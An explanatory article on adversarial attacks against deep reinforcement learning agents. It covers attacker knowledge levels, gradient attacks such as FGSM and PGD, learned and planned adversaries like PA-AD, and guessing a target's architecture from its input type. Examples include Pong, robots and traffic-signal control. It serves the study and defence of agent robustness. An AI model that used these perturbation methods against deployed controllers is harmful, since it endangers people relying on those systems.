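# Whitebox and blackbox attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and guessing a target network's architecture from its input

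## The agent, the attacker and the levels of access

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a road junction or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most well-known agents of the past decade choose their actions with a neural network. Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that changing a neural network's input in a way a person would overlook can completely alter its output. An attacker who makes such changes to an agent's input can cause it to miss the ball in a game or hold the wrong traffic light on green.

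How much harm an attacker can do depends partly on what they know. An attacker with a copy of the agent's network can calculate a harmful change directly, while one without it has to build a stand-in for the network, probe the agent from outside, or use a cruder method. Researchers classify these situations as whitebox, greybox or blackbox, but they use "blackbox" so loosely that two papers on blackbox attacks may describe quite different attackers.

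### An agent that plays Pong

Pong, the early video game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth, has been a test case since the first attack papers of 2017. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen), takes an action (up, down or stay) and then receives a reward. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses a version in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play goes on.

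The total reward over an episode is the return. In Atari Pong, an agent gains 1 for each point it wins and loses 1 for each point it concedes, and a game runs to 21. An agent that wins 21–5 therefore has a return of 16. If an attack makes it lose 5–21, its return falls to −16, and the damage is the drop of 32. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this sets agents apart from image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds whenever the label is wrong, but a wrong move in Pong does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle and loses a point when the ball is about to pass it.

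The raw Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, more than the early networks could process efficiently. The usual preparation shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 grey values and stacks the last four. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so the network needs several frames to detect movement, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The resulting observation has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which Huang, Papernot and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1 in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017).

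A policy is the function that turns observations into actions. One common way to get one is to train a Q-network, which estimates a Q-value for each action. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the design with a separate output for every action, so that one pass through the network yields all the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. If the Pong network outputs 0.8 for up, 0.7 for stay and −0.5 for down, the agent moves up. An attacker can make it stay put by changing the estimates only slightly, as long as "stay" ends up above "up". Other training algorithms, such as A3C, TRPO and PPO, produce a network that outputs a probability for each action instead.

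*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the standard Atari network layer by layer. The first layer applies 32 filters (small grids of weights) of 8 × 8 pixels, moving four pixels at a time. The second applies 64 filters of 4 × 4, and the third 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 units follows, and then the outputs. This arrangement of layers is the network's architecture, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, implements the same network in about twenty lines of code. The parameters are the learned numbers inside the network, and for a game with six actions these layer sizes imply about 1.7 million of them. An outsider might guess the architecture or copy it from a publication, but could not guess that many parameters.

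### Four families of network

A convolutional network slides its filters across an image, so it detects the same shape wherever the shape appears. It is therefore the usual choice for pixel input, as in the Pong agent.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. An agent with such a network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), can work without stacked frames because the memory can hold information from earlier frames.

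A transformer takes in a whole sequence at once and computes, for each element, how much weight to give every other element. Today's large language models are transformers, and an agent can use a transformer to process a stretch of its past observations and actions.

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with no built-in assumption about position or order. This kind of network suits short lists of measurements, such as the eight queue lengths and eight waiting times that the traffic-signal agent receives in Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*.

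Real agents mix these types. The Pong network is classed as convolutional, but its last two layers are fully connected and hold about 95% of its parameters.

### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that the attacker adds to an observation to make the target agent (the "victim" in many papers) act badly. The budget ε limits the size of δ, which is commonly measured with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the observation. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary distance. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

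Limits on the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms favour very different attacks. To make the limits comparable, Huang and colleagues set all three from a single value, ε. For an input with d numbers, a perturbation can have an ℓ∞ norm of up to ε, an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, or an ℓ1 norm of up to εd. The Pong input has 28,224 numbers, so √d is 168, and at ε = 0.001 the limits are 0.001, 0.168 and about 28.

| Norm | Limit at ε = 0.001 | What the attacker may do to the Pong input |
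|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | shift all 28,224 values, each by a thousandth of the range from black to white |
| ℓ2 | 0.168 | spread the change evenly, or concentrate it on fewer values |
| ℓ1 | 28.2 | turn 28 values from black to white and leave the rest alone |

In one of the paper's Pong examples, the ℓ1 attacker used this freedom to draw a fake ball below the real one. Rounding to 8 bits removes the ℓ∞ attacker's perturbation at ε = 0.001, because the 256 grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. The change is therefore invisible, but the attacker must write it into the agent's software after the image has become a list of decimals, since no screen or 8-bit camera feed could reproduce it.

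So a value of ε means little without knowing where in the system the attacker intervenes and how many frames they can alter. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) let the attacker alter only the newest frame, reasoning that the older ones are already in the agent's memory. They show a Pong perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.62. With an ε of 0.01, the ℓ2 norm could reach at most 0.84 on one frame of 7,056 pixels and 1.68 on all four frames.

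Differences in units also make attack budgets hard to compare. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets ε in the raw units of each robot's sensors, with values from 0.01 to 0.20 in one group of tasks and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving task, so the values alone don't show which attacker had more freedom. Saleh and colleagues express their ε in terms a traffic engineer can judge, with ε = 0.5 allowing 20 phantom vehicles on each attacked lane. Lin and colleagues use a time budget, capping the number of steps at which the attacker may interfere, because constant interference is easier to detect.

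### What the attacker knows

In a whitebox attack, the attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters. They can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast and in which direction each output changes as each input number changes. They use these gradients to find a damaging perturbation. In a greybox attack, the attacker knows only some details of the target, typically the architecture or the training algorithm but not the parameters. In a blackbox attack, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters.

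The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the levels in nearly the same way, and gives "architecture but not its parameters" as an example of greybox knowledge. In its definitions, a whitebox attacker also knows the training data. A blackbox attacker has minimal knowledge, perhaps none, but may be able to query the system, which means submitting inputs of their choice and seeing the outputs.

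Attack papers have never followed these definitions consistently. Huang and colleagues call two attackers blackbox, although both know the target's architecture. One also knows the training algorithm and its settings, can practise in the same game, and lacks only the random starting point of the target's training. The other has the game and the architecture but doesn't know the algorithm. Both are greybox under NIST's definitions and those above. Zhao and colleagues use "blackbox" for an attacker who has no access to the target's parameters, architecture, algorithm or even training environment, and can only watch the target play.

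Later papers give the attacker other levels of access. In *SEBA* (2025), a method for attacking agents that work from images, the blackbox attacker may query the policy for actions. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker has no information about the policy but trains their own agent in the undisturbed environment. Fan and colleagues give their attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching practice environment, but do not allow queries. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker who reads the observations of a team of agents but learns nothing about their actions.

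An attacker of an image classifier can collect pictures similar to the training set, but an agent has no fixed training set. Each new observation depends on the state of the environment and on what the agent just did, so an attacker who wants comparable data needs the environment itself. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) make this point in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call unlimited access to the environment "rather unrealistic", though for years it was the standard assumption behind blackbox attacks on agents.

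### Writing the access down

The remedy is to list the items separately and answer each one. In the table, "no" means either that the attacker lacks the item or that the attack does not use it. A query means that the attacker chooses the observation and sees the target's action. Under "observed actions", the attacker only records what the target does in ordinary play. The last column is for attackers who get only the observations.

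| Attacker | Parameters | Architecture | Training algorithm | Training environment | Queries | Observed actions | Observations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the item is for the Pong agent* | *about 1.7 million numbers* | *three convolutional layers, then 512 units* | *Q-learning* | *the game emulator* | *chosen frames in, action out* | *the paddle's moves* | *the screen, without the agent's commands* |
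| Lin and colleagues, timed attack | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Huang and colleagues, algorithm known | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Huang and colleagues, algorithm unknown | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Behzadan and Munir, attack through a replica | no | guessed | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Andam and colleagues, observation-reading attacker | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
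| *A spectator of the Pong agent* | no | guessed | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Some entries in the table follow from others. For example, a whitebox attacker has unlimited queries because anyone with the network's parameters can run it on any observation. Fan and colleagues also list whitebox queries as unlimited in a similar table.

The spectator in the last row watches the Pong agent on a public video stream. They see the frames and the paddle's moves, know that networks for images are usually convolutional, and can easily download an Atari emulator. For Pong, then, the "no" that Zhao and colleagues enter under training environment is a restriction they chose to impose on the attacker. It makes sense for the case they have in mind, an enemy aircraft whose manoeuvres the attacker can film but whose training simulator the attacker will never see.

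A single row in the table cannot fully describe Behzadan and Munir's paper, because the attacker's access differs between the threat model and the experiments. Zhao and colleagues mark the network structure as unknown to this attacker in their comparison table, but write in their review of earlier work that the attacker could periodically sample the target's parameters and architecture. Both descriptions have a basis in the paper. In the threat model, which sets out what the attacker can know and do, Behzadan and Munir deny the attacker the exact architecture but let them estimate it from the type of input. Images suggest a convolutional network, and speech suggests a recurrent one. In the first experiment, however, they copy the target's own network at intervals during training and compute perturbations on those copies, which is whitebox access. In the second, they try the same perturbations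 on another network of similar architecture, trained on the target's stored experience. The attacker works through a replica, as the threat model describes, only in the final experiment. Behzadan and Munir do not report giving that replica a different layout from the target's, so the experiments did not test the attacker's guess about the architecture.

The short paper therefore covers at least two levels of access. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey, *The Faults in Our π∗s*, lists their 2017 work under whitebox attacks on a trained agent, blackbox attacks on a trained agent, and blackbox attacks during training. The abstract and tables in other papers don't establish what an attacker who didn't know the architecture achieved, so a reader has to check the experiment.

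The seven columns leave out the reward, although Inkawhich and colleagues base a classification on whether an eavesdropper can pick up rewards, actions, both or neither. The columns also don't show how much the attacker observes. "Observed actions" means 500 recorded episodes in the work of Zhao and colleagues but only two in that of Saleh and colleagues, whose attacker also sees only 4 of the 16 numbers that the traffic controller receives. A tester should write the amounts into the cells.

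The table also doesn't record what the attacker can change, which can matter more than what they know. The spectator of the video stream, for example, knows a fair amount but can't change anything. Saleh and colleagues measured the effect of giving an attacker more control at a simulated junction in Cologne, where the average waiting time without an attack was about 5 seconds. An attacker who could only add phantom cars to the queue on their own approach raised it to 15 or 16 seconds by using a substitute, a network built to imitate the controller. Under the same restriction, an attacker with the controller's real gradients raised it to about 17 seconds, as did one with no knowledge who simply reported the longest permitted queue. A whitebox attacker who could alter every reported number in either direction raised it to about 56 seconds. These results cover only one junction and one controller,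 but comparing the unrestricted whitebox attacker with the restricted blackbox one would have made the effect of greater control look like an effect of greater knowledge.

### During training or afterwards, from inside the observation or across the net

An attack on a trained agent corrupts the network's input without changing its parameters. Huang and colleagues work in this setting, and Zhao and colleagues specify that training is over and the agent no longer makes random exploratory moves.

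The replica attack of Behzadan and Munir runs while the target is still learning. The attacker alters each new observation before the target receives it, so that the learning rule credits the action the attacker wants and the target gradually learns a losing policy. The damage is stored in the target's parameters and would remain after the attack ends. Because those parameters keep changing during training, a stolen copy goes out of date. Attacks on trained agents also produce low returns, but they make a competent agent fail, whereas this attack prevents the agent from becoming competent, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

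Finally, an attacker may act as another player instead of altering the target's observations directly. In Pong, the attacker would control the other paddle. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, give the example of a pedestrian who cannot add noise to the pixels of a car's camera but can walk in a way that produces an unusual image. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular target through ordinary moves. Because the target is frozen, the attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the environment and use normal reinforcement learning, with the target's defeat as the reward.

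The rules of the game, rather than an ε, limit what the attacker can do here. The attacker of Gleave and colleagues cannot see the target's weights or activations but has unlimited access to its actions. It trains against the target for 20 million time steps, under 3% of the number used to train the target. In the table this would be a qualified "yes" under queries, since the attacker cannot give the target arbitrary observations and must reach each position by playing.

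## Measuring the damage with full knowledge of the network

An attacker who has the target's parameters can compute its gradients by backpropagation, a procedure used to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts from an output quantity, such as the margin by which "up" beats "stay", and works back through the layers to find how much that quantity would change if each input number rose slightly. For the Pong agent, one backward pass gives a gradient of 28,224 slopes, one for each number in the observation. An attacker without the parameters who nudged the inputs one at a time would need about 28,000 queries to get the same gradient for a single frame, and would have to see the agent's action values as well as its moves.

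The damage a whitebox attacker does is the baseline for judging attackers who know less about the network. That damage depends on the attack used, and researchers found much stronger attacks between 2017 and 2021. Most of the figures below come from those years and from small agents, so they are of historical interest and don't show how vulnerable current systems are.

### The fast gradient sign method

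Suppose the margin between two actions were a linear function of the observation, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ would change it by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker can reduce the margin most by lowering each input with a positive weight by ε and raising each input with a negative weight by ε. The margin then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers are fragile. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

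A neural network is not linear, but its gradient supplies a linear approximation near any given observation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear solution to that approximation:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is a loss, a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the right answer, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input. An agent has no correct label for each input, as a classifier does, so Huang and colleagues assume that the agent plays well and treat its top-rated action as the correct one. J is then the negative logarithm of that action's probability, so raising J makes the action less likely.

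They also solve the linear problem for the other two norms. In the table, g is the gradient, d is the number of inputs and ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length of g.

| Limit on the perturbation | Best perturbation for a linear model | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm up to ε | ε · sign(g) | ε times the sum of all slope sizes |
| ℓ2 norm up to ε√d | ε√d · g/‖g‖₂ | ε√d · ‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 norm up to εd | move the inputs with the steepest slopes as far as they go, until the budget runs out | about the sum of the εd steepest slopes, if those inputs can move across the whole range |

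Any perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and any that satisfies the ℓ2 limit also satisfies the ℓ1 limit. Under the linear model, the ℓ1 attacker should therefore do at least as well as the other two at the same ε, and strictly better when a few pixels matter much more than the rest.

### A worked example with 28,224 inputs

In the earlier example, the Pong agent valued "up" at 0.8 and "stay" at 0.7, a margin of 0.1. Suppose this margin is linear in the 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.001, FGSM shifts each input in the direction that reduces the margin, and each shift reduces it by 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. Together, the shifts reduce the margin by 28,224 × 0.00001 = 0.282, nearly three times what the attacker needs. An ε of 0.00036 would have been enough.

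If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, the individual effects are the same size but mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.00001 × √28,224 = 0.00168, which is 1/168 of the FGSM shift. The margin of 0.1 is about 60 standard deviations away, so random noise of this size will practically never change the move. For one standard deviation to reach the margin, ε would have to be about 0.06. A tester who adds random noise to the screen and sees no loss of return therefore learns very little about what an attacker could do.

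The factor of 168 is an upper bound. For unequal weights, the ratio is the sum of their absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which cannot exceed √d. A gradient concentrated on the ball and paddles would give a smaller advantage over noise.

### Why a Q-network needs a softmax

A Q-network agent always takes the action with the highest value, so in the example its policy gives "up" a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. For almost every observation, a slight change to the screen leaves these probabilities the same, so their slope is zero and FGSM can't use it to determine which way to alter the screen.

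Huang and colleagues get round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. The values 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5 become 0.459 for "up", 0.416 for "stay" and 0.125 for "down". These probabilities respond smoothly to the input, and the gradient of the loss works out as

∇J = 0.416 (∇Q_stay − ∇Q_up) + 0.125 (∇Q_down − ∇Q_up)

The attack pushes the agent hardest towards the action with the second-highest value. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the agent still chooses whichever action has the highest value.

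### FGSM on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues tested the whitebox attack on agents trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN (the usual algorithm for a Q-network), TRPO or A3C. For each game and algorithm they trained five agents from different random starting points, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. At equal ε, the ℓ1 attacker did the most damage, as expected, because the ℓ1 limit allows every perturbation that the other limits allow.

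All the agents used the same smaller version of the standard Atari network, with two convolutional layers and 256 units, so architecture cannot explain why DQN did worse. However, the ranking of the algorithms is based on few agents. For A3C on Seaquest, only one agent was good enough to keep.

### Repeating the step

FGSM computes the gradient once and uses it for the whole budget. Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption but found that an input and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces. The networks were also markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. FGSM still works, but the linear sum only roughly estimates the shift, and the slopes at the end of the step may differ from those at the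 start.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sets out a version for agents:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the true observation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a step α in the direction of its sign.
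4. Clip any input that has moved more than ε from its true value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the search for the worst perturbation as half of a training method. The other half adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.

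Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran ten PGD steps per frame against ordinary DQN agents. The average return fell from 21 to −21 (the worst possible score) in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Their ε was 1/255, or one grey level, so an 8-bit image could store the perturbation, unlike those with an ε of 0.001.

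The same paper shows that full knowledge of the network can be of little help against a well-defended agent. One Pong agent, trained to keep its action values steady under perturbation, still scored 21 under both 10-step and 50-step PGD attacks. The paper also proves that no perturbation within the budget would change any of this agent's actions during the test games, so even an attacker who knew every parameter could do no damage within that budget.

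### A changed action may cost nothing

FGSM and ordinary PGD are designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. In the running example, replacing "up" with "stay" lowers the agent's expected future reward by 0.1, while replacing it with "down" lowers it by 1.3. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. They define the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value and use the gradient to raise its probability directly.

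Aiming for the worst action takes a larger perturbation, because the attacker has to close a larger gap. If the margin between "up" and "down" had the same weights as before, closing it would take an ε of about 0.0046, thirteen times as much as for "stay". With a smaller ε, the attacker might push towards "down" but fall short, leaving the agent's action unchanged.

Neither aim is reliably better in practice. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compared them on DQN agents with very small budgets. In Pong, lowering the probability of the best action cut the return from 21 to −10, while raising the probability of the worst action cut it only to 14. In RoadRunner, raising the probability of the worst action did more damage, cutting the return from 46,278 to 5,765, while lowering the probability of the best action cut it to 17,012.

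Wang combines the two ideas by minimising the average Q-value of the actions the agent would take on the false observation. An attacker without the Q-values can use the logarithm of each action's probability instead, provided the policy is optimal and has a suitable form. With seven PGD steps against ordinary PPO agents on Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival, Wang's attack and both older attacks almost completely disabled the target. Their results differed only against agents trained to resist attack, so the choice of objective seems to matter most when the attack budget is small or the agent is robust.

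### Attacks on continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint, so the attacker can't pick the worst action from a few options. Some training algorithms produce a second network, the critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The critic-based attack searches within ε of the true state s for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), where π(ŝ) is the action the policy takes when it sees ŝ.

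That formula must use the true state s, because the attack changes what the robot perceives but not where it is. Zhang and colleagues found that Pattanaik and colleagues had evaluated the critic at the false state instead, and that using the true state worked better.

The attack also has weaknesses that matter when a tester defines whitebox access. An agent doesn't use its critic after training, so someone who copies a deployed agent may get only the policy. If the critic is inaccurate, it gives the attack a poor direction. PPO and TRPO typically learn only V(s), the value of being in a state. Minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation that represents a state with low estimated value, but showing the agent that observation need not lead to a bad action.

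Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed two attacks that don't rely on the agent's own critic. In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker observes the trained policy and trains a new critic for it, with a penalty that keeps the estimated values from jumping when the action changes slightly. In the maximal-action-difference attack, the attacker uses no critic and searches for the false observation that changes the policy's output the most. If the policy outputs an average action with a fixed spread of noise around it, this means moving the average as far as possible. The search has to start with a little random noise added to the true observation, where the difference is zero, its minimum, and the gradient is therefore also zero.

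Their justification for maximising the difference is a theorem. It caps the value an agent can lose at α times the largest change in its action probabilities, where the change lies between 0 and 1 and

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no state can be worth more than 100. The cap therefore exceeds any possible loss once the probabilities can change by more than about half a percentage point. It guarantees that an agent is safe if its actions barely change, but it doesn't show that the largest change in action does the most harm.

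Testing an agent with only weak attacks can make it look robust when it isn't. An agent controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, had a return of 4,620 without an attack. Its return was 4,589 under the attack through V(ŝ), 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under the maximal-action-difference attack. Under Robust Sarsa, at the same ε, it fell to 914.

### The best possible adversary

All these attacks choose each perturbation for its immediate effect. Even the ones guided by Q-values assume that the agent will act normally from the next step onwards, although the attacker will interfere again. An attacker that planned ahead might accept a harmless-looking move now because it leads to more damage later.

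Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the best long-term attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. As in the training of an adversarial policy, the attacker treats the agent as part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state s and "acts" by choosing a false observation ŝ from the permitted set B(s). The agent responds to ŝ, the environment moves on from s, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty rules out observations beyond the budget. The agent's value V under the best attack satisfies

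V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a on seeing ŝ, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the environment then moves to s′, and R is the agent's reward. This is the standard equation for optimal decisions, with a minimum in place of the usual maximum. Known results about such problems therefore carry over. A best attack always exists, it needs no randomness, and it depends only on the current state.

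The proof applies to any fixed policy, including one with no neural network. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the policy that is optimal without an attack has a value of 100 from every state. An attacker who can make any state look like any other reduces that value to 0. An agent that acts at random earns 50 with or without an attack. So some of the damage comes from a network's oversensitivity to its input, which an attacker can find using gradients, and some from the policy's reliance on accurate observations. To exploit that reliance, an attacker needs to know how the agent behaves and how the environment changes.

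Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the proof into an attack by training a neural network to choose the perturbations. They put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best adversary. The Robust Sarsa attack made the four-legged Ant robot almost stop moving, cutting its return from 5,687 to 268, while the learned adversary made it run the wrong way and score −872. Training the adversary requires running the target repeatedly but doesn't require its gradients.

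The researchers also attacked agents whose policy was a recurrent network (an LSTM) instead of a fully connected one. With ordinary training, the strongest of six attacks reduced the recurrent agents' scores to 784 on the one-legged Hopper and −886 on the two-legged HalfCheetah, compared with 636 and −660 for the fully connected agents. The type of network made little difference to the damage until the researchers trained the agents against an adversary.

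### PA-AD: planning the attack and using the gradient

The learned adversary has to output a false observation at every step. For Hopper that is 11 numbers, but for an Atari agent it is 28,224, which is far too many to learn by trial and error in a reasonable time. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, reduces the problem by splitting the attacker in two. A "director" learns by reinforcement which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor" uses the target's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes it that way.

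If the agent always takes its top action, the director looks at the true state at each step and names an action, say "down". The actor then searches within the budget for the observation that gives "down" the largest lead over any other action. The agent acts, and the director learns from the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the agent samples its actions from probabilities, the director instead specifies which probabilities to raise and which to lower, and the actor pushes them as far that way as the budget allows. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's task is small.

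Sun and colleagues prove that this shortcut still yields an optimal attack on the original agent if the director solves its own problem perfectly. The proof also assumes that the actor finds the best perturbation each time, which gradient methods do only approximately.

The next table gives some of their results for DQN agents in the games and PPO agents in the robot tasks. The "strongest step-by-step attack" is the best of the earlier gradient methods they ran on each task. The learned adversary is the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues.

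| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Strongest step-by-step attack | Learned adversary, no gradients | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
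| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The gradient helps the adversary much more in the three games than on the robots. In the games, the adversary without gradients did little or no better than random noise after as much training as PA-AD. On the robots, it beat every step-by-step attack, and on HalfCheetah it also beat PA-AD. The size of the observation is a likely reason. The advantage of a gradient over random signs can reach a factor of 168 for a stack of Atari frames, but only √11, about 3.3, for Hopper's 11 readings, where random noise alone removed a third of the return. The robots' budgets are also much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

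A newer comparison, in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, reverses part of this ranking. In Breakout, FGSM cut a DQN agent's return from 356 to 34, while PA-AD cut it to 46. FGSM cut a PPO agent's return from 427 to 41, while PA-AD cut it to 66. The paper's own attack, AAT, uses a transformer to base each perturbation on recent observations, actions and perturbations. It cut the returns of agents from four training algorithms to between 6 and 8.

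The paper attributes PA-AD's weaker results to its failure to link each perturbation to the previous ones. The 2020 proof makes that doubtful. Against an agent without memory whose observation captures the full state, the best perturbation depends only on the current state, so linking perturbations may make a good attack easier to find but cannot improve on the best one. A properly solved PA-AD also cannot do worse than FGSM at the same budget, because it could have chosen any perturbation FGSM produces. Incomplete training or a difference in set-up is a more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues, attacking a different Breakout agent, had measured 44 for PA-AD and 86 for an attack with FGSM's objective.

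A whitebox result is a lower bound on the possible damage, because a better or more carefully tuned attack may do more. A weak whitebox attack also understates the value of knowing the network's parameters, because it narrows the measured gap between attackers who know them and attackers who don't.

### What the architecture gives on its own

An attacker who knows the target's exact architecture, including every layer and filter size, but none of its parameters can build a network of the same shape. They still can't compute the target's gradient, because each slope is a sum of products of weights. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer of a Q-network reverses every slope without changing the architecture. An attacker who followed a gradient with the wrong sign would strengthen the agent's preference for the right move.

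In the worked example, the attacker needs only the signs of the 28,224 weights, not their sizes. If a fraction q of the signs are correct, the margin shifts by (2q − 1) × 0.282. The signs in an untrained network of the right shape match about half of the target's, so the expected shift is zero. With 55% correct, the shift is 0.028, which is 17 times the standard deviation of random noise. About 68% is enough to overcome the margin of 0.1 and change the move.

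To do better than half, the attacker needs a substitute whose slopes resemble the target's, which they have to train on the same game or on records of the target's behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from separately trained networks of the same architecture still did damage, though less than those from the target itself. Knowing the architecture helps the attacker decide what kind of network to train. An attacker who doesn't know it has to guess, starting from the kind of input the agent receives.

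## Guessing the network family from the type of input

An attacker who has never seen the target's architecture usually still knows what kind of input it receives. Anyone watching the Pong agent, for example, can tell that it takes images as input. Behzadan and Munir's attacker guesses the architecture from the input type, on the rule that "image and video input may indicate a convolutional neural network", while speech points to a recurrent one.

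Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had already used the same shortcut against classifiers. They argued that not knowing the target's architecture was a minor obstacle to building a substitute network, because an attacker must at least know what goes into the target and what comes out, and can pick a network that suits both. An attacker who is unsure can train several substitutes with different architectures and keep the one whose attacks succeed most often.

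Neither paper measures how often such a guess is right. The rule's reliability depends on what developers build, which has changed considerably since 2017.

### Why pictures suggest convolution and speech suggests memory

Developers tend to choose a network whose structure matches the structure of the input, because such a network needs fewer parameters and learns from less data. For example, the first layer of the standard Atari network takes in 28,224 numbers and produces 12,800, because each of its 32 filters produces one number at each of 20 × 20 positions. Each filter covers an 8 × 8 patch in all four frames, so it has 256 weights, and the 32 filters have 8,192 in total. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need 28,224 × 12,800 weights, or about 361 million.

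Convolution reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 110 by connecting each output to a small patch instead of the whole screen. Using the same weights at every position reduces it by another factor of 400. This sharing also speeds up learning, since the network doesn't have to learn to detect the ball separately at each position.

A list of joint angles and speeds has no such regularity. The first three entries might describe a hip, a knee and an ankle, and the next three might be speeds, so a pattern learned in one part of the list doesn't apply to another. The list is also so short that sharing weights would save little. A fully connected layer of 64 units needs only 704 weights for the Hopper robot's 11 readings.

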